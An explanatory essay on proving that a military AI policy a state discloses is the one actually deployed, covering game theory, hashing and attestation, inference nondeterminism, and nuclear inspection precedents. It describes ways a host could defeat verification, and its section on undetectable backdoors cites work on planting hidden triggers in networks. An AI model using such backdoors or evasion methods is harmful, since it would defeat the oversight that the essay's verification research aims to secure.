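# Proving that a disclosed military AI is the one actually deployed

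## What has to be proved, and why a rival needs the proof

Verifying a disclosed military AI means confirming that the software a state has shown to others is the software that directs its forces. This is part of arms control verification, the methods states use to check each other's promises about weapons, and most of its tools come from computer security. States have long used satellites to count launchers and inspectors to measure missiles, but software is harder to check because it leaves no trace on the outside of the machine. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) gives the example of armed drones. The same aircraft can attack on a human's command or on its own, and only the control software differs.

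Suppose State A has 1,000 missile launchers, and an AI system decides when they may fire. A publishes the system's policy, meaning the trained model and the rules around it, and promises that this policy never fires first. Suppose also that engineers from a rival, State B, read the files and agree that a force run by this policy would fire only after an attack. This is a generous assumption, because Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Even then, B cannot tell from the files whether this policy runs the launchers, since A could have published one policy and installed another.

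A is the host, the state whose system is being checked and which physically controls it. B is the monitor. The disclosed procedure is everything A has revealed as determining what its military AI will do, which in practice is much more than one model file.

### Why publishing the code could help

The best theoretical case for disclosure comes from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (hold fire) or defect (strike first). With the usual numbers, both score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

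In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of a move. Each program can read the other before choosing its move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this method to a 1984 paper by McAfee. Tennenholtz also proved that, for any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to by punishing.

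A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one changed comment in the code is enough to make it defect against a program that is effectively the same. This matters because two rival militaries will never run identical software. Later designs avoid the problem. One program in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating and the chain stops.

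B has little reason to believe a bare promise from A not to fire first if A would gain by breaking it. Disclosure is attractive to A because a policy that B can read, and that responds to B's own policy, could make the promise believable in a single encounter, without a court to enforce it or a long history of good behaviour.

But the result rests on two assumptions that A and B cannot make. The first is that the programs run on a "shared computational devise". Both players give their files to one machine, which compares and runs them, so neither player can submit one program and play another. The second is that the moves the programs choose are carried out. Tennenholtz does not require the machine to have the authority to do this, and the paper assumes that the moves happen. Neither assumption holds in the coastal case, where A's policy runs on A's computers at A's bases and B holds only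 a copy.

Without the shared machine, the equilibrium no longer holds. A can show B the peaceful program and run a different one. The disclosed text matches B's program, so B's program holds fire and A gets a payoff of 5. B can anticipate this, so B ignores the text, and both sides return to a payoff of 1.

A check that sometimes catches the swap would restore part of what they lost. Suppose B has probability q of discovering a swap before either side moves, and defects whenever it does. Swapping then earns A an average of 5(1 − q) + q, against 3 for honesty, so honesty is at least as good once q reaches one half. In general, q must be at least (c − a)/(c − d), where c is the lone defector's payoff, a the payoff from mutual cooperation and d the payoff from mutual defection. If c is 100, for a first strike that settles a war, the threshold rises to 97/99, or about 98%. This toy calculation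 adds only a chance of detection to Tennenholtz's payoffs, and real standards of proof rest on more than one number, but it shows why a check that is good enough for commerce may be no use to B.

Recent experiments with language models also assume that the disclosed code is the code that runs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a model write strategy programs over ten rounds, with each player able to inspect the code its opponent had used in the previous round. They told some players to deceive. Those players wrote feints into their programs but did not do much better than their opponents. Any deception had to be in the code, where the opponent could look for it. A state could more easily deceive a rival by lying about which code it is running.

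### The seven links

Before B can rely on A's published policy, seven claims must all be true. A needs to break only one of them.

1. *Complete disclosure.* The published files include everything that determines when the launchers fire. A might leave out a small emergency module that can authorise a launch without consulting the policy.
2. *Faithful build.* Computers execute program files, which engineers produce by compiling source code that people can read. If A's engineers compile from a version with four extra lines, B has studied the wrong source.
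3. *Correct loading.* The launchers' computers load that program file and no other. At 40 of the 1,000 sites, say, technicians install something else.
4. *Real execution.* The program in memory does the computing. An altered processor could hold the right file and depart from its instructions when a particular radio signal arrives.
5. *Honest inputs and settings.* The policy fires only in answer to an attack, and it learns of attacks from radar. So A feeds it a forged radar track, and the genuine, unmodified policy "retaliates" against nothing.
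6. *Exclusive control.* No person or system outside the disclosed procedure can command the launchers. An officer with a manual firing key and a field telephone is enough to break this.
7. *Continuity after the check.* Whatever B confirmed stays true once its inspectors have gone home. Altmann thinks this is where advance inspection of weapon software fails, since the owner could quickly upload a modified version afterwards.

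Computer security can help most with build, loading and execution, and much less with the officer who holds the key. A proof could therefore be flawless on those technical steps and still leave B exposed.

### The basic tools

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. It changes if a single bit of the file changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Altmann notes that nobody can rebuild the original file from the hash either. B can keep the hash of the published policy and compare it with the hash of whatever it finds at a launcher.

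A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file, usually from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that file. This establishes who vouched for the file, but A can still sign a file that contains false claims.

Some component at the launcher has to compute the hash, and B has to trust either that component or a lower-level one that checks it. This chain of checks ends at the root of trust, the component that everyone assumes works as claimed and that every later check depends on. In commercial machines, it is typically a small circuit and a key that the manufacturer puts inside the chip.

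A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to isolate a program from the machine's operator and to report what was loaded. Cloud customers use TEEs to keep the server's owner from reading or altering their work.

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party a signed report of the software it has loaded. Typically, a chip in the machine hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, and the distant party compares that hash with the one it expected. Apple runs such a system for its AI cloud.

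### A cheat with a state's resources

Makers of commercial security hardware mostly design it to counter commercial threats. A cloud company that wanted to cheat its customers could do real damage, but it faces limits. It often buys its chips from a firm it doesn't control, and courts can order it to hand over its records. It also depends on repeat customers, so getting caught would cost it more than one stolen file is worth.

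None of this restrains a state-level adversary, meaning a host willing to cheat with a state's resources. The state owns the hardware and can take a chip apart in its own laboratories for as long as it likes. It can compel a supplier on its territory to hand over signing keys or produce a doctored batch. It also gains most by cheating once, at the decisive moment. A might run the published policy for nine years and replace it on the morning of the war, so B can infer very little from A's past compliance about what A will run that day.

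*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of AI chips with a built-in processor for proving how they are used, reaches a similar judgment about existing products. Designers of commercial security chips plan for weaker attackers, rush to market, and sell to buyers who are poorly placed to judge the result. Designers may also be distrusted. Observers have long speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie concede that a host could stop cooperating with verification at any time, but argue that the arrangement could still hold if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other reneges. That seems right for a slow build-up of forbidden drones. It is much less reassuring for a surprise salvo from 1,000 launchers, because B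 could respond in kind only after the missiles had landed.

### Why an honest host might still refuse

Even if A is telling the truth, it has good reasons to keep B's inspectors away. Files that show when the launchers hold fire also show B which radar tracks the system ignores and how long it waits. Proof also requires access to bases, chips and networks. The think tank CNAS (2022) counts the transparency that monitoring requires among the main obstacles to arms control. Altmann expects that armed forces would reject software inspection as much too intrusive. According to a Lawfare article on drone forensics, advanced military drones may carry encryption and self-destruct functions so that rivals learn nothing from a captured one.

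*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) models how this can end in war. One country has a secret strength and a secret weak point, which lies in one of two places. Its rival will not launch a sneak attack if both places are equally likely, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors could confirm the country's strength, but the same inspection would show them where the weak point is, so a strong country may refuse it. If the rival already thought strength unlikely, it then offers too little in negotiations, and the two fight.

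Their remedy is for each side to reveal its secrets only to a counterpart whose own decision-making device is committed to the agreed behaviour. This works mathematically, but it requires each side to know which device the other is really using, and B cannot establish that about A. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe such abilities as "inaccessible to current systems".

A could accept a narrow proof that confirms the published policy governs the deployed system and reveals as little else as possible. How to check a commitment without exposing the rest of the configuration is one of the open questions Aarne and Petrie list for military systems.

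### What states offer today

A short search of public sources up to November 2026 turned up no state that has offered a rival this kind of proof for a military AI. The closest example is a promise reported that month, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

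Two months earlier, the same governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Neither measure includes any means of verification, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes both as confidence-building rather than arms control.

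There are proposals for actual proof. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might want to show each other that their drones require a human in the loop, but they call the hardware for doing so "quite speculative". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the problem of ensuring that nobody can swap out the checked chip once a conflict starts. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended work on technical means to change that. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are more hopeful and name intrusive inspections, limits on features visible from outside, and restrictions on computing hardware as possible routes. Of these, B could learn which program is in a launcher only through intrusive inspection.

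States sometimes sign arms treaties with weak checks or none. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls its record of violation notorious. There is not yet a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN forum that has discussed them for more than a decade is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in November 2026 its parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

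## What a disclosed military AI policy consists of

If State A published its launcher policy, State B would receive a large folder of files. An AI system includes more than its weights, though people often equate the two. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training sets in a neural network. They produce no decisions until other software runs them, and A can change most of that software without changing the weights file.

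B therefore needs the manifest, a signed list of every part of the disclosed procedure and each part's hash. For the launchers, the manifest must cover the weights, architecture, inference code, numerical precision, random seed, sampling rule, mission parameters, target and identity databases, connected tools, fallback rules and update procedure.

### What each part can change

If A retrains the network or alters a single number in it, the weights file gets a new hash and B can see that something has changed. In every other example below, the hash of the weights stays the same.

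The architecture is the plan for combining the weights. It specifies how many layers there are, how they connect, and what each output stands for. If the network has two outputs, "hold" and "fire", and A swaps their labels in a configuration file, every decision reverses.

Inference code loads the weights, does the arithmetic and turns the result into an order. In August 2025, an optimisation on Anthropic's servers caused some Claude models to favour words that made no sense in context. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A compiler bug affected another Claude model for almost two weeks. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic blamed "infrastructure bugs alone", so by Anthropic's account the weights were sound throughout.

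Numerical precision is how many digits the computer keeps at each step. Suppose a launcher may fire when the network's score for "attack" reaches 0.991. A score of 0.9905 is too low, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between about 0.9883 and 0.9922, so the computer rounds the score up to 0.9922 and the launcher may fire. Calculations labelled "32-bit" can also be less precise than the label suggests. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, warn that modern NVIDIA chips typically round the inputs of such calculations to about three decimal digits unless an engineer turns this off, and that the usual switch for doing so doesn't affect some of the code.

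The sampling rule turns the network's probabilities into one order. Suppose the network gives "hold" 98% and "fire" 2%. A rule that always takes the most likely option produces "hold" every time. A rule that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities produces "fire" twice in 100 draws on average, so if all 1,000 launchers drew independently, about 20 would fire. Computers generate these draws from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. If A is allowed to choose the seed, it can try values in a laboratory until one produces "fire", which would take about 50 attempts on average. It can then load that value on the morning of the war.

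Mission parameters include the defended zone, the alert level and the definition of an attack. If A changes that definition from a missile impact to a hostile radar lock, the same network fires much earlier. A chatbot's equivalent is the system prompt, the standing text that a language model receives before each request. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that this followed an update to upstream code. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction had accidentally ended up in the system prompt. The faulty version ran for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by Wccftech.

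Much smaller edits can also change a model's outputs. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for one of Meta's Llama models puts the date in the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence.

The target and identity databases hold the radar signatures that the system uses to distinguish an airliner from a missile. By relabeling one entry, A can make the system treat a routine patrol flight as an incoming weapon.

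Connected tools are other programs that the policy calls, such as a tracker that merges readings from several radars. A doctored tracker could report flocks of birds as missiles. If the tool runs on a remote server, B should insist on the hash of the program itself, because A could list the server's address and later change what runs there.

Fallback rules apply when the network produces no usable output, for example because two sensors disagree or the link to headquarters fails. If A changes the rule for ten seconds of lost contact from "hold" to "fire", it can start a war by disconnecting that link.

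The update procedure specifies who may replace any other part of the manifest, whose signature they need, and how much notice they must give. Changing the procedure does not immediately change how the AI behaves. But if A drops a requirement to give B 30 days' notice, B can rely on the rest of the manifest only until the next upload.

An entry labelled "weights" could also conceal a second policy. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that some model files mix weights with program code, which can run as soon as a computer loads the file. B should therefore accept only formats that hold only numbers.

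### Hashing and signing the folder

A hash tree lets A and B agree on one number for the whole folder. A's software hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. If A edits one line of the fallback rules, that file's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root.

The tree also lets A reveal one file at a time. To prove that the file of fallback rules belongs under the agreed root, A gives B the file and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. B needs at most four of these hashes for ten files and 20 for a million. B can then recompute the path to the root without seeing the target database. A must add a long random string to any short file before hashing it. Otherwise, B could recover a secret alert threshold by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

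Software companies have started signing models in a similar way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, that lists the hash of every file in a model's folder and covers the list with a single signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry also gives the file's location. The location matters because swapping two genuine files can make a different system.

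The list goes into a standard format called an in-toto statement, which ties a claim to the hashes of the items it concerns. Several people can make claims about the same model. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal by ralphbean on the software site GitHub, every such statement refers to the model's root hash. B's engineers could add their own signed statement that they had read this version of the policy on a particular date.

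Owners of long-lived signing keys have to guard them and replace them after a theft. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids the need for such keys. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training software proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a record that outsiders can inspect. The developer publishes the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute its hashes and check the signature and the proof, even after the certificate has expired. The log makes it hard for a rogue insider to release a model in the company's name without anyone noticing.

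NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. IBM also signs models, and the command in IBM's *Signature verification* makes the checking program ignore a few files that belong to Git, the tool that manages the download. This is harmless for an ordinary customer, but at a launcher A could hide another policy in any ignored file. B should therefore treat any file not listed in the signature as a failure.

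A is unlikely to register its launcher policy with a public service, and the OpenSSF standard also accepts private keys. A log would still help if B held a copy and A's launch crews accepted only manifests listed in it. A could not then sign one manifest for B's engineers and another for its crews without B seeing both.

If the hash of a file at a launcher matches the manifest, B knows that it has studied exactly that file. Matching hashes solve what Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call the "edit problem", the risk that someone alters a model between its audit and its delivery. They treat the question of whether a system's predictions come from the audited model separately. A matching file on a disk cannot answer that question, or prove that the disclosure was complete or the build faithful.

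A signature doesn't show what happened before the signing. Google (2025) guarantees signed models only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, and here A owns that infrastructure. Tan and colleagues would have developers sign further claims about the training data, scripts, random seeds and chips, and tie them to the exact file so that nobody can attach them to another model. This makes it harder for A to change its story later. But signing a claim that the training data contained no surprise attacks doesn't prove that the claim is true.

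### Identical files, different answers

Two computers with identical files can produce different outputs even when nobody is cheating. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 0.1. A large network does billions of additions, and the software orders them for speed.

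Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation comes mainly from the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause, since repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical bits every time.

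To measure the effect, the lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed removes the randomness of sampling but leaves these numerical differences in place.

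Consistency makes a model slower. In the lab's test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. The developers of SGLang, a widely used inference program, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic routines for matrix multiplication reach 95–98% of the standard speed on recent NVIDIA chips. The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a single request that needed a deterministic answer cut the throughput of a batch of 11 requests by 56%.

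This should matter less to A than to a cloud company. A launcher has few radar tracks to judge, so A can fix the batch size at one. A has good reason to do so if the policy is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the other inputs in a batch can affect which sub-networks are chosen, so the decision on one radar track could depend on which other tracks arrived at the same moment.

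Getting the same output from different chips is harder, and it matters because A will have bought its 1,000 launchers over many years and B will want to rerun the policy on its own machines. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of test problems, using three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chips. Calculating in 32-bit precision cut this to 0.51% or less. Their method, which also fixes the order of addition in most of the network, cut it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still produced different text because the method did not fix the order of addition in one part of the network.

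They trace the flips to near-ties. At about 1% of steps, the second-choice token was at least nine-tenths as likely as the first, so a small rounding difference could reverse their order. Extra precision makes flips proportionally rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In ordinary use, many flips are harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of "that" replacing "the", which may leave the final answer just as correct. But a launcher's whole answer may be one token long, so a single flip could change all of it.

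Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) set the strictest standard so far in *Vosti*, calling a system deterministic only if the same prompt and sampling state always give bit-identical scores, however the server schedules its work. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular inference program, with two settings for each. On a small Llama model, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. On Google's Gemma 3, all four had mismatches in every type of test. Their own program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they supply machine-checked proofs for its scheduling and main calculations. It is slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM. Their guarantee assumes one fixed configuration, including the platform, and they point out that a deterministic system can still compute the wrong thing.

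The manifest should therefore include the chip model, the batch size and the exact arithmetic routines. Without them, B may be unable to tell a swap from a rounding difference, so A could hide a real swap or B could wrongly suspect one. Where exact agreement is impossible, B has to allow some tolerance, which A may be able to exploit.

### Policies that change in service

A military system usually changes after its inspection. A needs to add new radar signatures and fix security flaws, and it may want to retrain the network on recorded sensor data. A could disclose a frozen model, an update rule or a behavioural bound.

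With a frozen model, A commits to one root hash, and any change requires a new manifest. This gives B the clearest proof but puts A at a military disadvantage, because A cannot quickly fix a flaw, and an input that causes the policy to make an error once will keep doing so at all 1,000 sites. A could partly reduce this disadvantage by freezing the network and the fallback rules while leaving the identity database open to change. The hash tree would show B which branch had changed. But one false entry in that database could make the policy fire, so B would have to inspect each change to it.

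An update rule lets the model change, provided that A produces each new version by a disclosed method from disclosed data. B could check this by repeating the training, but it would need the data, including recordings from A's radars that reveal what those radars can detect. B would also have to reproduce the training run bit for bit, or accept a new model that only roughly matches the one B trained. If each launcher learned separately from its own radar, A would soon have 1,000 different models, each with its own hash.

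A behavioural bound is a promise that the system will never do certain things, whatever model it runs. A could enforce the bound with a short, fixed program between the network and the launcher that blocks any order to fire until two independent sensors have confirmed an impact on A's territory. A could then keep the network secret and retrain it as often as it liked. But A has to tell B exactly when the launchers cannot fire, and B might use this to plan an attack that destroys them before the condition is met. A also gives up the option to fire while enemy missiles are still in the air.

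The bound seems to be the best option for the launchers, since B needs only a frozen hash for a program of perhaps a few hundred lines. It works only if every order to fire passes through that program and the sensor reports have not been falsified.

### Disclosed but not understood

Even if A publishes everything and every hash matches, B's engineers cannot work out what a network does by reading its weights, as they can with a fallback rule. They can test the network instead. If it never fires first in 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios, B can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 scenarios of the same kind. This result doesn't rule out that A trained the network to treat a special signal as an order to fire.

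Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor and that static analysis, which examines a model without running it, can miss subtle ones. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find, even one with full access to the weights.

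Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, partly addresses this problem. Researchers can now find patterns of activity in large language models that correspond to recognisable concepts, and they can sometimes trace how those patterns lead to a particular answer. In experiments, they have also uncovered some flaws that colleagues had planted. But these methods explain only parts of a model's behaviour on the inputs someone thought to try, and they cannot yet guarantee how a large network will behave on every input. Most developers would never build the kind of backdoor described in the 2022 proof, but a state-level adversary could hire people to build one.

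B therefore has good reason to ask for the short blocking program even if A has published the whole network. If the sensor data is accurate and nothing can bypass that program, a backdoor in the network could not make the launchers fire first.

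## How nuclear inspectors learned to trust equipment they did not control

State B needs accurate information about something State A keeps secret, and must get it from a device on State A's soil. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem with warheads for more than thirty years. Warheads emit gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector can test whether a sealed container holds a real one. But the full readings could reveal the weapon's design, as Kütt and Glaser explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019).

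### Counting warheads through a canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, designed a neutron detector to tell them apart, according to Sandia Lab News.

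The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the inspections worked. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at two Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the data. These readings became the benchmark for later inspections, at which the Americans measured each canister from the outside. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

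The inspectors largely avoided the problem of trust. The measurement was so crude that both sides could record and plot the same data, so none of it had to be hidden from either side. The inspectors could also catch a lie by looking inside a canister.

The two START treaties later used the same type of detector to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. By then, the host had plenty of access to the monitor's equipment. The first treaty's annex, in the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, required the monitor to hand over one of each item, except the calibration source, for the host to buy or examine. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the monitor sent equipment 30 days before an inspection. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that the host could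 spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling the equipment with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. The monitor mostly checked that the detector responded to a known radioactive source, and did little or nothing to check the counter's software for tampering.

### Who touches it last

To measure a warhead directly, inspectors need an information barrier, a combination of technology and procedures that lets an instrument give an agreed answer while hiding the secret data behind it. The answer may be a green light for "pass" or a red one for "fail". A must be sure that no other information gets out, and B must be sure that the light is correct.

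Arms control engineers call A's task certification and B's task authentication. The two sides want much the same design. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) lists 14 design principles, including simplicity and complete documentation, and 10 of them serve both tasks.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument alone. Before certifying it, A's engineers want to open it in private and look for a hidden transmitter or memory, but while they have it, they could add a switch that turns the light green on command. B's engineers therefore want a private look afterwards, but they could add the transmitter that A was looking for. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz recommends treating equipment as supplied by whoever last had sole control of it, even if it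 is an ordinary commercial product. If A buys a detector from a shop and has it ready when B's inspectors arrive, B should treat it as A's detector.

Once the instrument has measured a real warhead, it may contain secrets, so A will not let B take it home. B therefore can't examine the one instrument whose result matters.

### The procedure, step by step

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose a way for both sides to gain confidence at the same time. The two sides first design the instrument together, and neither may include a "black box", meaning any part the other does not fully understand.

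They should also keep the design simple. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), guidance published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, advises engineers to disable unused hardware and, if possible, do without an operating system. An older processor may be better than a faster one with many unnecessary features. The casing should block signals in both directions, so that data cannot leak out and A cannot send in a command by radio.

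B also has to worry about where the parts come from. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, recommends "blind buys", in which the buyer conceals its identity so that nobody knows which parts to doctor. The same precaution applies to compilers. Tolk also advises buying enough critical chips for the whole life of the treaty, from a single production lot if practical, because identical chips are easier to compare.

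A then certifies several identical instruments. B picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. B's engineers can use X-rays and microscopes to compare the one they take home with the agreed design, and can even destroy it, since nobody will use it again. The remaining units go into storage under both sides' seals.

If B chooses at random from a batch of instruments, it can learn about the one it may not open by dismantling others. Suppose A delivers ten, and B uses one and dismantles another. If A has doctored all ten, B will find out, provided its engineers can recognise a doctored unit. A's best gamble is to doctor five. It then has a 28% chance that B uses a doctored unit and dismantles a clean one, and a 50% chance that B dismantles a doctored one. If B dismantles five units, A's best chance of success falls to 10%. B cannot reduce it further without a larger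 batch, since A can always doctor one unit and hope that B uses it.

These odds hold only if A cannot swap the chosen instrument overnight. Both sides therefore have to keep track of it until the inspection. B relies on seals, which show whether somebody has opened a container but do not stop them. Kouzes and colleagues advise pointing a camera at the seal as well, so that a cheat must defeat both at once. Vavrek and colleagues are more pessimistic and assume that a host with a state's resources can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

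Just before the inspection, A and B test the chosen instrument together on a source whose contents they know. This is difficult because the instrument measures kilograms of plutonium or uranium, which only A can supply and which must stay in A's facility. MacArthur and colleagues think the two sides could make standards that A owns and B trusts, but they cannot see how to put one in the instrument without A knowing which it is. They suggest an electronic pulse generator that imitates the signals from a detector, which could test everything except the detector.

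Even a perfect source does not rule out a hidden switch, a feature that makes the equipment behave correctly in tests and give false answers in use. Tolk warns that performance tests will not find one. B might find it by taking a unit apart, but only if its engineers can understand what they see inside.

### Two attempts to build the instrument

The UK and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had worked together on such research. The UK could not show Norway anything that might help it build a bomb, so the engineers started with cobalt-60, which would not, in place of weapons material. According to the UK government, this let both teams discuss every technical problem freely. Hoibraten (2011) reports that they built two prototypes from one agreed design, one in each country.

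The later version measures the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, two forms of plutonium, and shows only whether it is above an agreed threshold. A high ratio indicates weapons-grade material. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tested the instrument in 2012 on samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The team then improved the analysis and tested the instrument again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. By 2015, it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments were still working out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in the field.

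A 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons establishment showed why the setting matters. British staff played the hosts and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts would not share building plans or explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not rule out that the building might help the hosts fake a reading, and they never settled on an inspection strategy. Trusting every chip in the instrument would not have solved this problem. B would face the same problem at A's launchers, where an untampered computer may receive a false radar signal.

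Kütt and Glaser, at Princeton University, concentrated on the chips. Most earlier teams had promised simplicity but used complex parts. One instrument ran on Windows XP, and another contained five computers. Kütt and Glaser built their device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute. They designed two circuit boards to connect the computer to a radiation detector.

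They give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It has too little power to run much hidden software alongside the real program, and its designers in the 1970s had no reason to plant a flaw for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip in enough detail to reconstruct its entire circuit, and others have built a working copy from separate transistors.

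The instrument compares an object with a template, a recording from a trusted reference item. It sorts 262,144 gamma rays by energy into 12 groups. For each group, it squares the difference between the measured count and the template's count, then divides by the template's count. It then adds up the 12 results, and the total is low if the object matches the reference item. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the totals for the two were clearly separated. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection.

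Kütt and Glaser did not test the device on a warhead. B would also still need proof that the chip on the board is a real 6502, because A could put a modern chip in a 6502's casing. Factories still make the 6502, so a unit may be much younger than its design. Kütt and Glaser suggested X-ray microscopy or some way of confirming the chip's age, but had not yet developed either. The template is another weakness, because it contains secrets and someone has to store it.

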